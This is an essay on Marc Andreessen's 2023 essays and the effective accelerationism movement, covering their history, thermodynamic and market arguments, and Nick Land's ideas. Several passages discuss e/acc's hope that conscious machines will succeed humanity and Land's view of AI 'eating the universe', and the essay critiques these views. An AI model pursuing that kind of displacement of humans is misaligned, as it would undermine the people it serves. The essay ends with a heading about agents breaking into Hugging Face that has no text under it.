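# Marc Andreessen's 2023 essays and effective accelerationism: shared ideas and mutual promotion

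## The two essays, the movement and how each promoted the other

Effective accelerationism, usually written "e/acc" and pronounced "ee-ack", is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its followers want faster technological progress, above all in artificial intelligence (AI), and want markets to steer it with as little government interference as possible. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen became its most prominent supporter in 2023 and published two long essays in praise of technology that year: "Why AI Will Save the World" on 6 June and "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on 16 October. The essays cannot have inspired e/acc, though journalists have often treated them and the movement as one thing, and at least one has credited Andreessen with inspiring it. E/acc was already a year old when the first essay came out, and three months before that Andreessen had asked the movement's founders,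 in a live audio broadcast, whether his views counted as e/acc.

### The people and the setting

Andreessen became known in the 1990s as a co-founder of Netscape, the company behind an early web browser. He later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), where he is a general partner. He was writing manifestos before the AI boom, including "Why Software Is Eating the World" in 2011 and "It's Time to Build" in 2020.

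The leading figure in e/acc is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who once worked on quantum computing at Google. Until December 2023 the public knew him only as "Beff Jezos", a play on the name of Amazon's founder. Another of e/acc's founders posts under the pseudonym Bayeslord. According to Nadia Asparouhova's winter 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, *Tech Strikes Back*, the group began early in the Covid pandemic, when Verdon and a handful of other pseudonymous users started meeting late at night on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms, to talk about where the world was going. Many of them worked for large technology companies, found the work dispiriting, and used pseudonyms to avoid trouble with their employers.

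They also shared a dislike of AI safety and effective altruism (EA). AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, up to and including human extinction. EA is a movement to do the most good by evidence and reasoning, and it has funded much of that work. The name "e/acc" is a jab at EA's. The two movements disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, quotes Verdon as giving an existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence a "zero or near zero probability". Many effective altruists think the risk is large enough to justify going slower, although, as Molly White points out in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, they still push for the technology's development. E/acc's founders don't reject all safety work. Asparouhova quotes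 Bayeslord calling "reliability engineering" valuable; he objects to letting fear determine the pace of development.

These were niche arguments until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop developing anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In May the Center for AI Safety published a statement warning of the "risk of extinction from AI", which leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed. According to Asparouhova, e/acc's supporters were disheartened that the people building the technology were themselves calling for caution.

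### What the essays argue

The June essay, which a16z published on its website, reads as an answer to those warnings. Andreessen argues that intelligence lies behind nearly every improvement in human life, that AI will extend it, and that developing AI is therefore a moral obligation. He then takes up five fears. He writes that AI will not decide to kill us, because it is not alive and has no goals. This is his weakest answer, since the people he is arguing with do not think a machine has to be alive to pursue a badly chosen goal. He also rejects the fears that AI will ruin society with harmful speech and misinformation, cause mass unemployment, and make inequality much worse. On jobs, he relies on a standard economic argument: higher productivity lowers prices, which leaves people with money to spend on other things, and the new demand creates new work. He accepts the fifth fear, that AI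 will help bad people do bad things, and proposes enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. He worries most that China might win "global AI dominance", so he wants the West to drive AI into its economy as fast as it can.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) extends his case from AI to technology as a whole. He argues that societies grow or die, and that of the three sources of growth (population, natural resources and technology), only technology can drive growth forever. He considers free markets the best way to organise technology. He calls the combination of the two the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Nick Land, and wants to feed it intelligence and energy until both are almost free. He also wants to multiply energy use a thousandfold and thinks the planet could hold 50 billion people. Much of the text is a creed of short sentences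 beginning "We believe". He writes that any deceleration of AI will cause deaths, and he calls such preventable deaths "a form of murder". Near the end, he lists enemies that include central planning, monopolies and the precautionary principle.

### Who endorsed whom, and when

Verdon announced e/acc in a tweet in May 2022. He has since admitted that it was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious message, and Asparouhova reports that several readers replied by asking, with an expletive, what e/acc was. On 10 July 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which they presented as quickly put together. This page of bullet points starts with the physics of how life arose, then describes capitalism as a form of intelligence, and concludes that intelligence must leave biology behind to reach the stars. It was the fullest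 of the early e/acc texts but not the first, since it ends by referring readers to an "original post by Swarthy".

The founders explained themselves to Andreessen in a Twitter Space at the start of March 2023. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, asked many of the questions. A listener's notes are available as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) ("pmarca" is Andreessen's handle). They read as a paraphrase, so the wording may not be exact, though one of Verdon's remarks, about talented engineers "crushed by top-down bureaucracy", also appears almost word for word in Asparouhova's essay. According to the notes, Verdon said that the group had decided to troll EA, and he thought that someone called Zesty had come up with the name. Bayeslord described audiences of five to twenty people at three or four in the morning. He also said that keeping the ideas vague had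 helped them spread because critics had less to attack. He was partly motivated by a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how a future technology might destroy civilisation. In his admittedly loose summary, Bostrom's remedy was global surveillance and a world government, neither of which Bayeslord wanted to live under.

Masad then asked Andreessen how he had come to accelerationism. Andreessen replied that he was not sure he was "a full effective accelerationist". He said the great problem since the 1970s had been stagnation. Without growth, he argued, politics turns into a fight over how to divide what already exists, so society needs to "slam the throttle forward as hard as possible". He asked whether that view counted as e/acc.

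"Nailed it," said Verdon.

No better evidence exists on who influenced whom. Andreessen already held the view when he encountered effective accelerationism, and he could state it without the movement's physics. The movement's founders gave him a name for it and a group of people who already used that name.

The June essay does not mention e/acc. Andreessen endorsed it publicly through his profile on Twitter, which Musk renamed X that July. The earliest dated report that clearly describes the tag in his profile is from 7 September 2023, when The Irish Times wrote that Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their profiles. Business Insider had already called e/acc a theory "embraced by Marc Andreessen" in a headline on 28 July, so he may have added the tag some weeks earlier. He had added it at least five weeks before the manifesto.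 Asparouhova also lists Chris Prucha of the software company Notion, Ciaran Lee of Intercom and the science investor Jim O'Neill among the people whose attention e/acc had caught. She says that some of the people on her list used the tag, but does not specify which.

Some later accounts confuse this sequence. In December 2023, Smith (2023) wrote in *Can Marc Andreessen’s e/acc techno-optimist vision work in fusty old Europe?* that Andreessen had inspired the subculture. His older essays, which many startup founders had read, could have done so, but the two from 2023 did not. Mother Jones gives the correct order, in which the movement began with a few anonymous Twitter accounts in 2022 and culminated in the manifesto.

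The manifesto itself was Andreessen's biggest favour to the movement. It closes with 56 "patron saints of Techno-Optimism", whose work he tells people to read in place of footnotes, and @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord are the first two names. Their position means nothing. The list is alphabetical by first name and the "@" sign sorts before the letter A, which is also why a third Twitter account, @PessimistsArc, comes ahead of Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith. Their presence means a good deal, since it put two pseudonymous posters on a reading list with Friedrich Hayek and Richard Feynman. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* noted at the time that he linked directly to both accounts and had "e/acc" in his own Twitter name. Yet the label appears nowhere in his text. The manifesto declares a belief in "accelerationism", which Andreessen defines as the deliberate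 propulsion of technological development, and leaves out the "effective". (Anyone who searches the Substack version for "e/acc" will find it once, in a reader's comment above the essay.)

Andreessen was less reserved a month later. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and many people in Silicon Valley blamed directors who worried about AI risk. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, reported that Andreessen posted "E/acc!" the next afternoon. He also reposted a thread that began with Matt Parlmer, the founder of a manufacturing company, jeering at the people he held responsible. Verdon replied to Parlmer too, and advised his followers to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". Both men supported the same side in the same conversation that weekend, though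 Lichtenberg does not report that either addressed the other.

Forbes revealed Verdon's identity on 1 December, against his will, and said this was in the public interest. Pirate Wires, a technology publication sympathetic to him, called it doxing and asked why a man with an early-stage startup and 50,000 followers merited the attention. Andreessen's endorsement is a fair part of the reason. By the end of the month Verdon was giving interviews under his own name, including a long one to the podcaster Lex Fridman.

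### What the founders did for Andreessen

There is less evidence that the movement promoted Andreessen. The clearest case is the March broadcast, when Verdon and Bayeslord appeared with him in front of their own followers and Verdon described his views as e/acc, but neither essay existed yet. Lichtenberg, Asparouhova and 404 Media all describe Andreessen's gestures towards the movement, but none of them quotes Verdon or Bayeslord recommending something he wrote. In Mollman's (2023) account of the Fridman interview, *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, the billionaires Verdon holds up as models are Bezos and Musk. The two founders posted so much that they may well have praised the essays at some point. Still, most of the documented promotion came from Andreessen, a famous investor whose attention gave the movement useful publicity.

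Both sides had money at stake. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and he closes the June essay by saying that he and the firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can. 404 Media argued that leaving decisions about AI to the market, as the manifesto recommends, favours venture capitalists like him over everyone else. Verdon founded Extropic, a startup that designs a new kind of AI chip and announced a $14.1 million funding round in December 2023. Speaking as Beff Jezos in the March broadcast, he warned that regulators might try to exert control through the supply of AI chips and said he wanted to build on "completely different substrates", but listeners had no way of knowing that he had a company working on this.

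No reliable report documents a financial tie between the two men, such as an investment by a16z in Extropic, but both stand to gain if governments do not regulate AI and its hardware. That does not make their arguments wrong. Andreessen concedes in the June essay that impugning an opponent's motives is not enough, and the same standard should apply to him.

### What became of the label

On 30 December 2023, Mollman listed Andreessen and Tan among the people who put "e/acc" on their profiles. By June 2026 Andreessen had removed the tag from his, while Verdon still used it. Nobody seems to have reported when Andreessen removed it, and he does not appear to have given a reason. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues that the accelerationists did themselves great damage in that period by supporting Donald Trump. That might have made the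 label less attractive, but there is no evidence that it was Andreessen's motive.

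## The thermodynamic argument for acceleration and Andreessen's version of it

Verdon and Bayeslord, unlike Andreessen, built their case for growth on physics. They subtitled the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* "a physics-first view", and their bullet points contain an argument in four steps:

1. When an outside source keeps supplying matter with energy, as the sun does on Earth, the matter rearranges itself to capture more free energy (the part of a system's energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder). Verdon and Bayeslord call this dissipative adaptation and credit it to the physicist Jeremy England.
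2. Life, evolution and intelligence are cases of this process. Living things replicate because more of them can use up free energy faster, and intelligence helps them find it. Capitalism is supposed to be a case too.
3. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy, and so it favours bigger and smarter civilisations.
4. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up.

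### What England's physics shows

England, then at MIT, asked how much heat a thing must give off to copy itself. He began with the fact that the motions of particles can in principle run backwards. In a system whose surroundings stay at a steady temperature, the likelihood of any path relative to its reverse depends only on the heat the path releases. Each extra unit of heat makes the reverse about 2.7 times less likely relative to the forward path. (The unit is kT, Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature, or about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules in a warm flask of bacteria.) So a process that gives off a lot of heat is hard to undo. This result compares a process with its own reversal and does not rank one possible future above another.

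England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied the idea to anything that makes copies of itself. Let g be the rate at which a replicator produces a copy, and d the rate at which a copy falls back into the exact ingredients it came from. Then

Δs + Q/kT ≥ ln(g/d)

where Δs is the change in the system's internal entropy during one replication, Q is the average heat released, and ln is the natural logarithm.

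Suppose copies form 1,000 times as fast as they revert. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the internal entropy change and the heat must add up to at least 6.9 units. If copying makes the system more orderly, lowering its internal entropy by 2 units, the heat must be at least 8.9 units. For a ratio of a million, the minimum total is 13.8 units, so a thousandfold gain in speed or durability only doubles it.

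The inequality sets the minimum heat a replicator must release, given how quickly it copies itself and how long it lasts. It can only rule out replicators that release less. If the minimum is 6.9 units, a replicator that releases 10 and one that releases 10 million both satisfy it, and nothing in it implies that the second will be more common. In an earlier draft of the paper, England (2012) compared a self-copying RNA molecule, which doubles in an hour and has a half-life of four years, with a hypothetical DNA version that has a half-life of 30 million years. The RNA has to release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and its chemistry supplies about 10. The DNA would have to release 16, so it could not copy itself that quickly using the same chemistry.

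He was also impressed by how little heat organisms waste. MIT News reported in 2013 that, by his estimate, the bacterium *E. coli* gives off at most about six times as much heat as it must, which he called "relatively close to the maximum efficiency". E/acc's version of the theory, by contrast, implies that a successful organism would use as much energy as it can.

England's relation can also be read more favorably to the accelerationist argument. The mathematical physicist David Ruelle, who rederived it in *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), notes as one consequence that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster. The extra heat raises the maximum growth rate, but chemistry determines how close the replicator gets to it.

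In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, Kolchinsky (2024) argues that the bound puts no useful limit on living things, because they hardly ever undergo the kind of decay that England's d describes. A dying bacterium does not turn back into the sugar and oxygen it consumed. Nor could a replicator usually decay this way. If copies usually disappeared by reverting on their own, thermodynamics would require that they usually appear on their own too, rather than by being copied, so they would not be replicators.

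If d means ordinary death instead, growth and death are separate processes and no general law connects them. Kolchinsky uses *E. coli*'s death rate, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, and gets a minimum of 7.6 units. That is less than a cell dissipates by splitting one molecule of ATP, its fuel. England estimates that the bacterium produces 3.3 × 10¹¹ units. He had derived his much tighter limit by calculating how unlikely it is that every protein bond in the cell would break within one generation.

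The step from copying to "dissipative adaptation" comes from a later paper, *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014), which compares two possible futures for the same driven system. In its equation, the logarithm of the odds of one future over the other is the sum of four differences: how many microscopic arrangements each future covers, how easily the system can get there and back, how much heat it gives off on average along the way, and (with a minus sign) a correction for how much that heat fluctuates. Verdon and Bayeslord presumably got "exponentially" from this equation, since each extra unit of heat multiplies the odds by 2.7 if everything else is equal.

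Perunov and colleagues explain their equation by varying one term while holding the others fixed, but other things are seldom equal, and a high enough barrier can outweigh any amount of heat. The equation also counts the heat released while a structure forms, so a structure could take a great deal of dissipation to make and then dissipate nothing. The researchers argue for a "general tendency" towards states that absorb and dissipate energy reliably, and illustrate it with simple models of random hopping between energy levels. This is an interesting hypothesis about driven matter, but it is far from a forecast about civilisations.

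### From bacteria to civilisations

Thermodynamics determines which direction a process can go, but not how fast. Wooden beams would release a lot of heat if they burned, yet they can stand for centuries because something has to start the fire. Similarly, whether a civilisation that could capture more energy will do so depends on its engineering, politics and luck, which the second law of thermodynamics doesn't determine.

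Verdon's answer to this is that artificial intelligence offers a way past the barriers that keep people from the free energy around them. He described it this way in July 2026, when he explained his philosophy again on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu. This is a fair description of what technology does, but it doesn't show that the universe favours the societies that develop it. Verdon also says in the interview that lifelike matter is "extremely rare", which would be odd if the universe exponentially favoured it.

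Fire is another problem for treating dissipation as the measure of progress. A forest fire captures free energy, dissipates it much faster than the trees did, and even makes copies of itself, so by that measure it would count as progress. The best reply is that a fire burns out. The 2022 text already mentions turning energy into "utility" as well as entropy, and Verdon now treats persistence as central. He told Manifold that he judges a form of life by how much energy it uses to maintain itself and how long it lasts, and that he wants to maximise the "coherence time of civilization".

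This answers the fire example, but lasting a long time and using a lot of energy are different goals. A society with a fixed stock of uranium would last longer by burning it slowly. Verdon could reply that energy nobody captures is lost, which is true of starlight because stars shine whether or not anyone collects it.

His own work suggests that he doesn't really value dissipation either. When asked what he was proudest of, he named the computing hardware his company is developing, which he says will get 10,000 times more intelligence out of each watt. He calls the total amount of intelligence "the ultimate good" and calculates it by multiplying a civilisation's power supply by its intelligence per watt. A machine that produces the same intelligence with less heat is an improvement only because he has decided that intelligence is what counts, and he did not get that judgment from the second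 law.

### Whether anyone should follow the universe

Even if the universe did favour civilisations that use more energy, it would not follow that people ought to help. A reader made this point in a comment under the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that it is the will of the universe for her body to return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the ecosystem. The doctor is right about the chemistry, but it would be monstrous to deny her treatment for that reason.

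Verdon's best defence is a slogan he repeats on Manifold, "accelerate or die". He argues that genes, ideas and institutions all compete to persist in a changing world, and that those that don't change get replaced. For instance, a society could deflect an asteroid only if it had kept advancing its technology. This makes the argument practical advice to grow for those who want a place in the future, rather than a claim that everyone has to obey the universe. The woman with cancer could accept that advice, since she wants to live too.

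This argument is much better than the 2022 one and makes almost no use of thermodynamics. It depends on whether faster AI development makes survival more likely, which Verdon's opponents deny. They also want to survive, but they think a badly designed AI might kill everyone, so telling them that survival matters does not address the disagreement.

He also says nobody can stop progress, while warning that his opponents might stifle it through a world government. Both could be true if he means that someone, somewhere, will always continue it. In that case, the physics supports a prediction about the very long run but gives little guidance on what any particular country should do now.

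The hardest objection is that energy use doesn't track welfare, since it can rise because people are heating their homes or because armies are fighting a war. Verdon told Manifold that when rationalists ask why he wants to maximise suffering, he answers, "What is suffering?" He says it isn't objective from a physical standpoint. He regards pleasure and pain as noisy signals of whether an organism is likely to persist, and thinks that people who pursue pleasure directly end up with slot machines and drugs. He considers free-energy capture a better measure because it comes from the equations of physics.

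Pain may well have evolved as an alarm, but it is still unpleasant to experience. Civilisation is also absent from the equations, so Verdon can't use absence as a reason to ignore suffering unless he ignores civilisation too. England explains in the 2012 draft that a list of atoms and their positions doesn't identify a bacterium, so he imagines asking a microbiologist to look at every possible arrangement and count the live ones. Physics can be applied once somebody has said what to count. Verdon has chosen to count persistence and intelligence, which is a value judgement like any other. He doesn't apply it consistently, since he also complains that the regime his opponents want would cause "a lot of suffering".

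Verdon seems to know that the theory is unfinished. He says he hopes to set it out in peer-reviewed papers with people from the circle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose work he now cites. That may create a new difficulty, because the two theories use the term "free energy" differently. In Friston's work, it is a statistical quantity that reflects how badly an organism predicts its surroundings, and organisms try to keep it low. In e/acc, it is fuel, and more is better. Verdon believes the two ideas are compatible, and he will need to show why in the papers.

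### Andreessen's energy without entropy

Andreessen writes in the manifesto that "energy is life," which could pass for an e/acc slogan, but his explanation is about human welfare, not physics. He says that without energy people have darkness, starvation and pain, and with it they have light, safety and warmth. He never mentions entropy or thermodynamics in the text.

Andreessen's programme is at least as ambitious as Verdon's. He wants to raise everyone to the energy consumption "we" have, then increase "our" consumption 1,000 times, and then do the same for everyone else. Nuclear fission would supply the power at first (he regrets that the United States never built the 1,000 reactors Richard Nixon called for in 1973), and fusion would follow. He also wants to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". His aim is to lower prices, which he uses to measure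 abundance. He thinks that if intelligence and energy were almost free, every physical good could become as cheap as a pencil.

Energy is therefore a means for Andreessen, while Verdon treats capturing it as the measure of progress. Andreessen's version avoids most of the problems above. A forest fire doesn't count as progress on his view, because it makes nothing cheaper. He also doesn't need to derive a duty from the laws of nature, because he starts from what is good for people. But he does need evidence that more energy keeps making lives better. That is easy to believe for poor countries, but the link is weaker among rich ones. Italians use less than half as much energy per person as Americans and live several years longer.

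Leaving out thermodynamics also lets Andreessen miss that nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, however cleanly they produce it. Americans use very roughly 10 kilowatts each, averaged over day and night. Eight billion people using 1,000 times as much would release about 80,000 trillion watts, nearly half of what the Earth receives from the sun. The planet would become unbearably hot even if the reactors emitted no carbon dioxide. Andreessen writes that energy use can grow without harming the natural environment, but that is wrong on Earth at the scale he proposes. Most of the energy use would have to move into space. Verdon at least talks about shifting much of the world's computing to a swarm of satellites around the sun.

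Andreessen knows e/acc's physical argument. On 22 August 2025, a16z reissued his conversation with James Ellis on the podcast Hermitix as *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*. The episode spends about six minutes explaining effective accelerationism and nearly six more on "Thermodynamics, Life, and Human Progress". The firm's summary mentions the movement's "thermodynamic roots" but does not make clear whether Andreessen endorsed the argument or only described it. a16z does not give the original date, but a chapter on superconductors suggests the summer of 2023, when a Korean team's report of a room-temperature superconductor was briefly famous. If that date is right, Andreessen could already explain the thermodynamic case when he published the manifesto that October, and chose to leave it out.

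## Techno-capital: markets as a form of intelligence, and whether they serve humans

Andreessen didn't use e/acc's physics, but he and the movement's founders both describe technology and markets as a single self-reinforcing process, techno-capital. They took the word from Nick Land, an English philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, moved to Shanghai, and became a leading writer of "neoreaction", an online movement hostile to democracy. Land doesn't think techno-capital serves humanity, which makes him an awkward source for a manifesto about human abundance.

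### Land's version

Land opened a 1994 talk called "Meltdown" by saying that a "technocapital singularity" had captured the Earth. He said the capture began when Renaissance rationality and ocean navigation set off runaway growth in trade. Markets would "learn to manufacture intelligence", and politics would struggle to keep up. Bloggers were quoting the passage long before e/acc existed. *Technocapitalism* (Hickman, 2014) begins with it.

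Land explains the mechanism more plainly in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*. A thermostat works by negative feedback, turning the heating down when the room gets too warm, whereas capitalism works by positive feedback. Trade pays for industry, industry produces more to trade, and each round is bigger than the last. Land thinks this loop has no purpose except its own growth, and he calls mankind "its temporary host, not its master."

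Land had put it more luridly in a 1993 essay quoted in Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*. He called the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity.

Land also argues that anything able to keep society accelerating is capital by definition. That makes his confidence in capital's victory hard to test, because whatever wins would count as capital under his definition.

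### Shared wording and older sources

Verdon and Bayeslord call capitalism "a form of intelligence" in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Fifteen months later, Andreessen called the market economy "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence". He had talked with both founders in between, so he may have picked up the phrase from them. But the founders credit the idea to Land in a footnote, and Andreessen had also read Land. The word "discovery" points to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who described competition as a discovery procedure.

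Hayek also accounts for most of what the two texts have in common on central planning. He argued that the facts an economy depends on, such as what people want and what they would give up to get it, are scattered among millions of people. Prices convey them, and no planning office could collect them. Andreessen gives this argument under Hayek's name. Verdon and Bayeslord reach the same conclusion in the language of control engineering: regulators use crude models of a chaotic system, see only part of it, and receive reports that lose accuracy on their way up the hierarchy. The founders think planners would fail even with total surveillance, because any model that humans can understand is too simple. (If that is the obstacle, a sufficiently capable AI might be able to plan an economy after all, which is presumably not what they had in mind.)

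Land got a good deal of this from Hayek too. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, an interview with the philosopher Lê, he says that for general outlook "Hayek is the guy". The notes and the manifesto could therefore resemble each other because both draw on Hayek, directly or indirectly, and not because Andreessen took the ideas from e/acc.

"Variance" looks like a more promising sign of e/acc's influence on Andreessen. It is central to the case e/acc's founders make against regulation, and Andreessen lists "embracing variance" among his values. But venture capitalists have their own reasons to like variance, since a fund can lose money on most of its companies and still do well from one enormous success. Andreessen had been a venture capitalist for more than a decade before e/acc existed.

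The wording differs on where the process leads. Verdon and Bayeslord look forward to its limit, which they, like Land, call the "technocapital singularity". Andreessen describes a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upward forever, and he never mentions a singularity. He cites the futurist Ray Kurzweil to explain the acceleration. Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns holds that technological advances tend to speed up further advances.

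E/acc may have influenced Andreessen's phrasing, but he could have written every line about markets without it. In *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), Mattie Colquhoun, who writes about accelerationism and blogs as XG, dismissed the movement as a rebranding of "neoliberalist market optimism". That is about right for the economics in both texts, but it leaves out what Verdon and Bayeslord want the economics to lead to.

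### What Fisher's theorem can support

The most distinctive argument about markets in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* comes from biology. Verdon and Bayeslord cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which in their version holds that a population's average fitness changes in proportion to its variance in fitness. They conclude that a society has to maintain variance to stay adaptable, and that heavy regulation suppresses that variance.

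The theorem that the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930 is narrower. Fisher showed that natural selection raises average fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring an organism leaves, at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness. This is the part of the variation that comes from adding up the average effects of individual genes, which parents reliably pass on. It excludes differences due to luck or to combinations of genes that sexual reproduction breaks up. The theorem covers only the change that selection causes, so a worsening environment can lower fitness at the same time.

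A simple case shows how it works. Suppose a population contains two equally common types, and offspring inherit their parent's fitness exactly. One type leaves 0.9 offspring and the other 1.1, so the average is 1. In the next generation the first type makes up 45% of the population and the second 55%, and the average becomes

0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 1.1 = 1.01

which is a rise of 0.01. If the two types leave 0.5 and 1.5 offspring instead, their shares become 25% and 75%, and the average rises by 0.25. A spread five times as wide has produced a gain 25 times as large. This is what Verdon and Bayeslord like about variance, and so far they are right.

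Now suppose the difference was luck, and the lucky parents' offspring do no better than anyone else's. The average stays at 1 however wide the spread. Companies succeed partly through lasting advantages, like a better production process, and partly through good timing. Only the lasting advantages would count, and the founders don't make this distinction.

Selection also uses up the variance it depends on. In the second example, the gain shrinks from 0.25 to 0.15 after one more generation and approaches zero as the fitter type takes over. Continued gains require a supply of new types. In an economy, a dominant company that buys its rivals can cut off that supply, and an antitrust case might restore it, so someone who values variance should sometimes support government intervention. Andreessen writes that markets prevent monopolies, but that claim doesn't follow from Fisher's theorem.

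The founders' analogy leaves out two larger things, welfare and permanent loss. A cigarette company can outgrow its competitors because its customers can't quit, and under the analogy that would make it fitter. Or suppose a high-variance policy brings faster growth but also a 1% chance, in each generation, of killing everyone. Growth will look excellent until that happens, but the chance of lasting 100 generations is only about 37%. Variance is worth having when failures stay small, as they do when a restaurant closes.

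The founders have a partial answer in a footnote. They like the idea of "network states", self-governing communities that would compete for members under different rules. If one failed, the others could learn from it. But this helps only with failures that stay inside one state, and people who worry about AI fear failures that would spread beyond it.

Their better reply is that planners lack the knowledge to do any better. Even if a market could make a fatal mistake, officials might not see it coming, and if they guess wrong they might ban the technology that would have prevented a disaster. This is a serious objection to governments choosing which technologies an economy should develop. It is a weaker objection to limits on a particular danger, because a government can forbid a factory to poison a river without knowing what the factory should make. And if nobody can predict a chaotic society,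 Verdon and Bayeslord can't predict that acceleration will end well. They come close to admitting this when they describe e/acc as "having faith" in the process of adaptation.

### Whom the process is for

Verdon and Bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that they don't care whether minds run on brains or on something else. Some in the movement, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists. They want machines to carry consciousness to the stars, and they think building the technology for this is one of the best ways to help civilisation grow.

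They compare attachment to the human form to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They also point out that humans would never have appeared if every ancestral species had been scared of its evolutionary offshoots. That gives humans a reason to be glad about the past, but it would have been little comfort to the ancestors.

The founders say nobody needs to worry about "zombies", intelligent machines with no inner experience, because conscious intelligences will outcompete them. The founders offer no evidence for this. They assume that consciousness appears once intelligence is large and complex enough, and that it then gives an advantage nothing else could match. If they are wrong and unconscious machines inherit the universe, their hope of spreading the "light of consciousness" will have failed.

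Andreessen wants people to stay in charge. He writes that the techno-capital machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is" and that it "works for us". He uses Land's term to make the opposite claim. Lê draws the same contrast in an Aeon essay, republished as QOSHE's *The no-human future* (2026). The essay traces accelerationism to Land's "ecstatic philosophy of human extinction" and argues that the technologists who expect paradise from it have misunderstood it. This seems fair as intellectual history. Andreessen can give the term a new meaning, but he still needs a reason to think Land was wrong.

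His reason is that a sale happens only if buyer and seller both gain, so a company that wants to grow has to offer people something they want. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value and the rest goes to society. This is good evidence about the past, when companies needed people as workers as well as customers.

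Andreessen thinks people will always have work, because of comparative advantage. Even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some of the work to others. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on. If a machine can do a day's work for a dollar, few employers will pay a person much more than that. Andreessen could answer that prices would collapse too, so a dollar would buy plenty. That might be true of shoes, but it is less likely to be true of land, or of electricity, which the machines also need. People who owned shares in the machines would do very well, so the machines would serve at least those people.

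Land has commented on Silicon Valley's interest in him several times since the autumn of 2025. When Compact asked how much influence he had there, he said he had "no idea" and wasn't in regular contact with anyone in the industry. He also thought the question reversed cause and effect, because in his view the future produces the ideas and his writing is only one place where they appear. He told Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, that the present acceleration "isn't progress" and that nobody can command the process, though people can move with it. Andreessen, by contrast, assumes that people can command it when he writes of the "deliberate propulsion" of technology.

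Land was more cheerful in San Francisco in early 2026, after a week of meeting people in technology whose work thrilled him. Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a repost of a New Yorker article, describes a party there where about a hundred people came to see him. The musician Grimes asked him whether people could direct the machines towards human ends, or whether AI would eat the universe. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful". The article also reports that Andreessen has called Land his "favorite philosopher". Land doesn't discuss the manifesto in any of these conversations, but his answer to Grimes is sharply at odds with its claim that techno-capital "works for us".

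### Toasters and successors

In the June essay on a16z's website, Andreessen dismisses the fear that AI will cause human extinction by contrasting AI with animals. He argues that billions of years of evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is code that people build, own and control. He calls the fear a "category error" and writes that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will.

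Verdon and Bayeslord, the founders of effective accelerationism, can't accept Andreessen's picture of AI as a tool like a toaster, because their plan amounts to handing the universe to machines. Andreessen also rejects the idea that today's AI is a tool but tomorrow's will be a mind, since he calls it superstition to think that AI will "at some point" develop a mind of its own. If machines can become conscious successors that seek out resources among the stars, nobody can rule out a conflict with them on the ground that machines have no goals. To reassure people about extinction, Verdon and Bayeslord therefore have to argue that the successors would treat us well, or that the future could go well without us.

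Andreessen's theory of markets also undermines his argument that AI won't turn on humans because it is no more alive than a toaster. He believes that a market, which isn't alive either, is an intelligence that explores and adapts. He also writes that techno-capital puts natural selection to work on ideas, which then become products. AI models are products too, and they undergo selection when developers keep the ones that get things done. Land accepts the parallel between markets and AI. He told Lê that AI safety and anti-capitalism are "strongly analogous", since both try to keep an intelligence under human control.

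According to a16z's summary of the Hermitix interview, Andreessen explains why AI is "best understood as code". Land gave Compact a better description of language models: "You train it, rather than being able to program it." Engineers write the software that trains and runs a model, but most of its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that the training process sets.

Even a chess program pursues a goal without being alive or, as far as anyone knows, conscious. It works towards checkmate, adjusting its moves to its opponent's.

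### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

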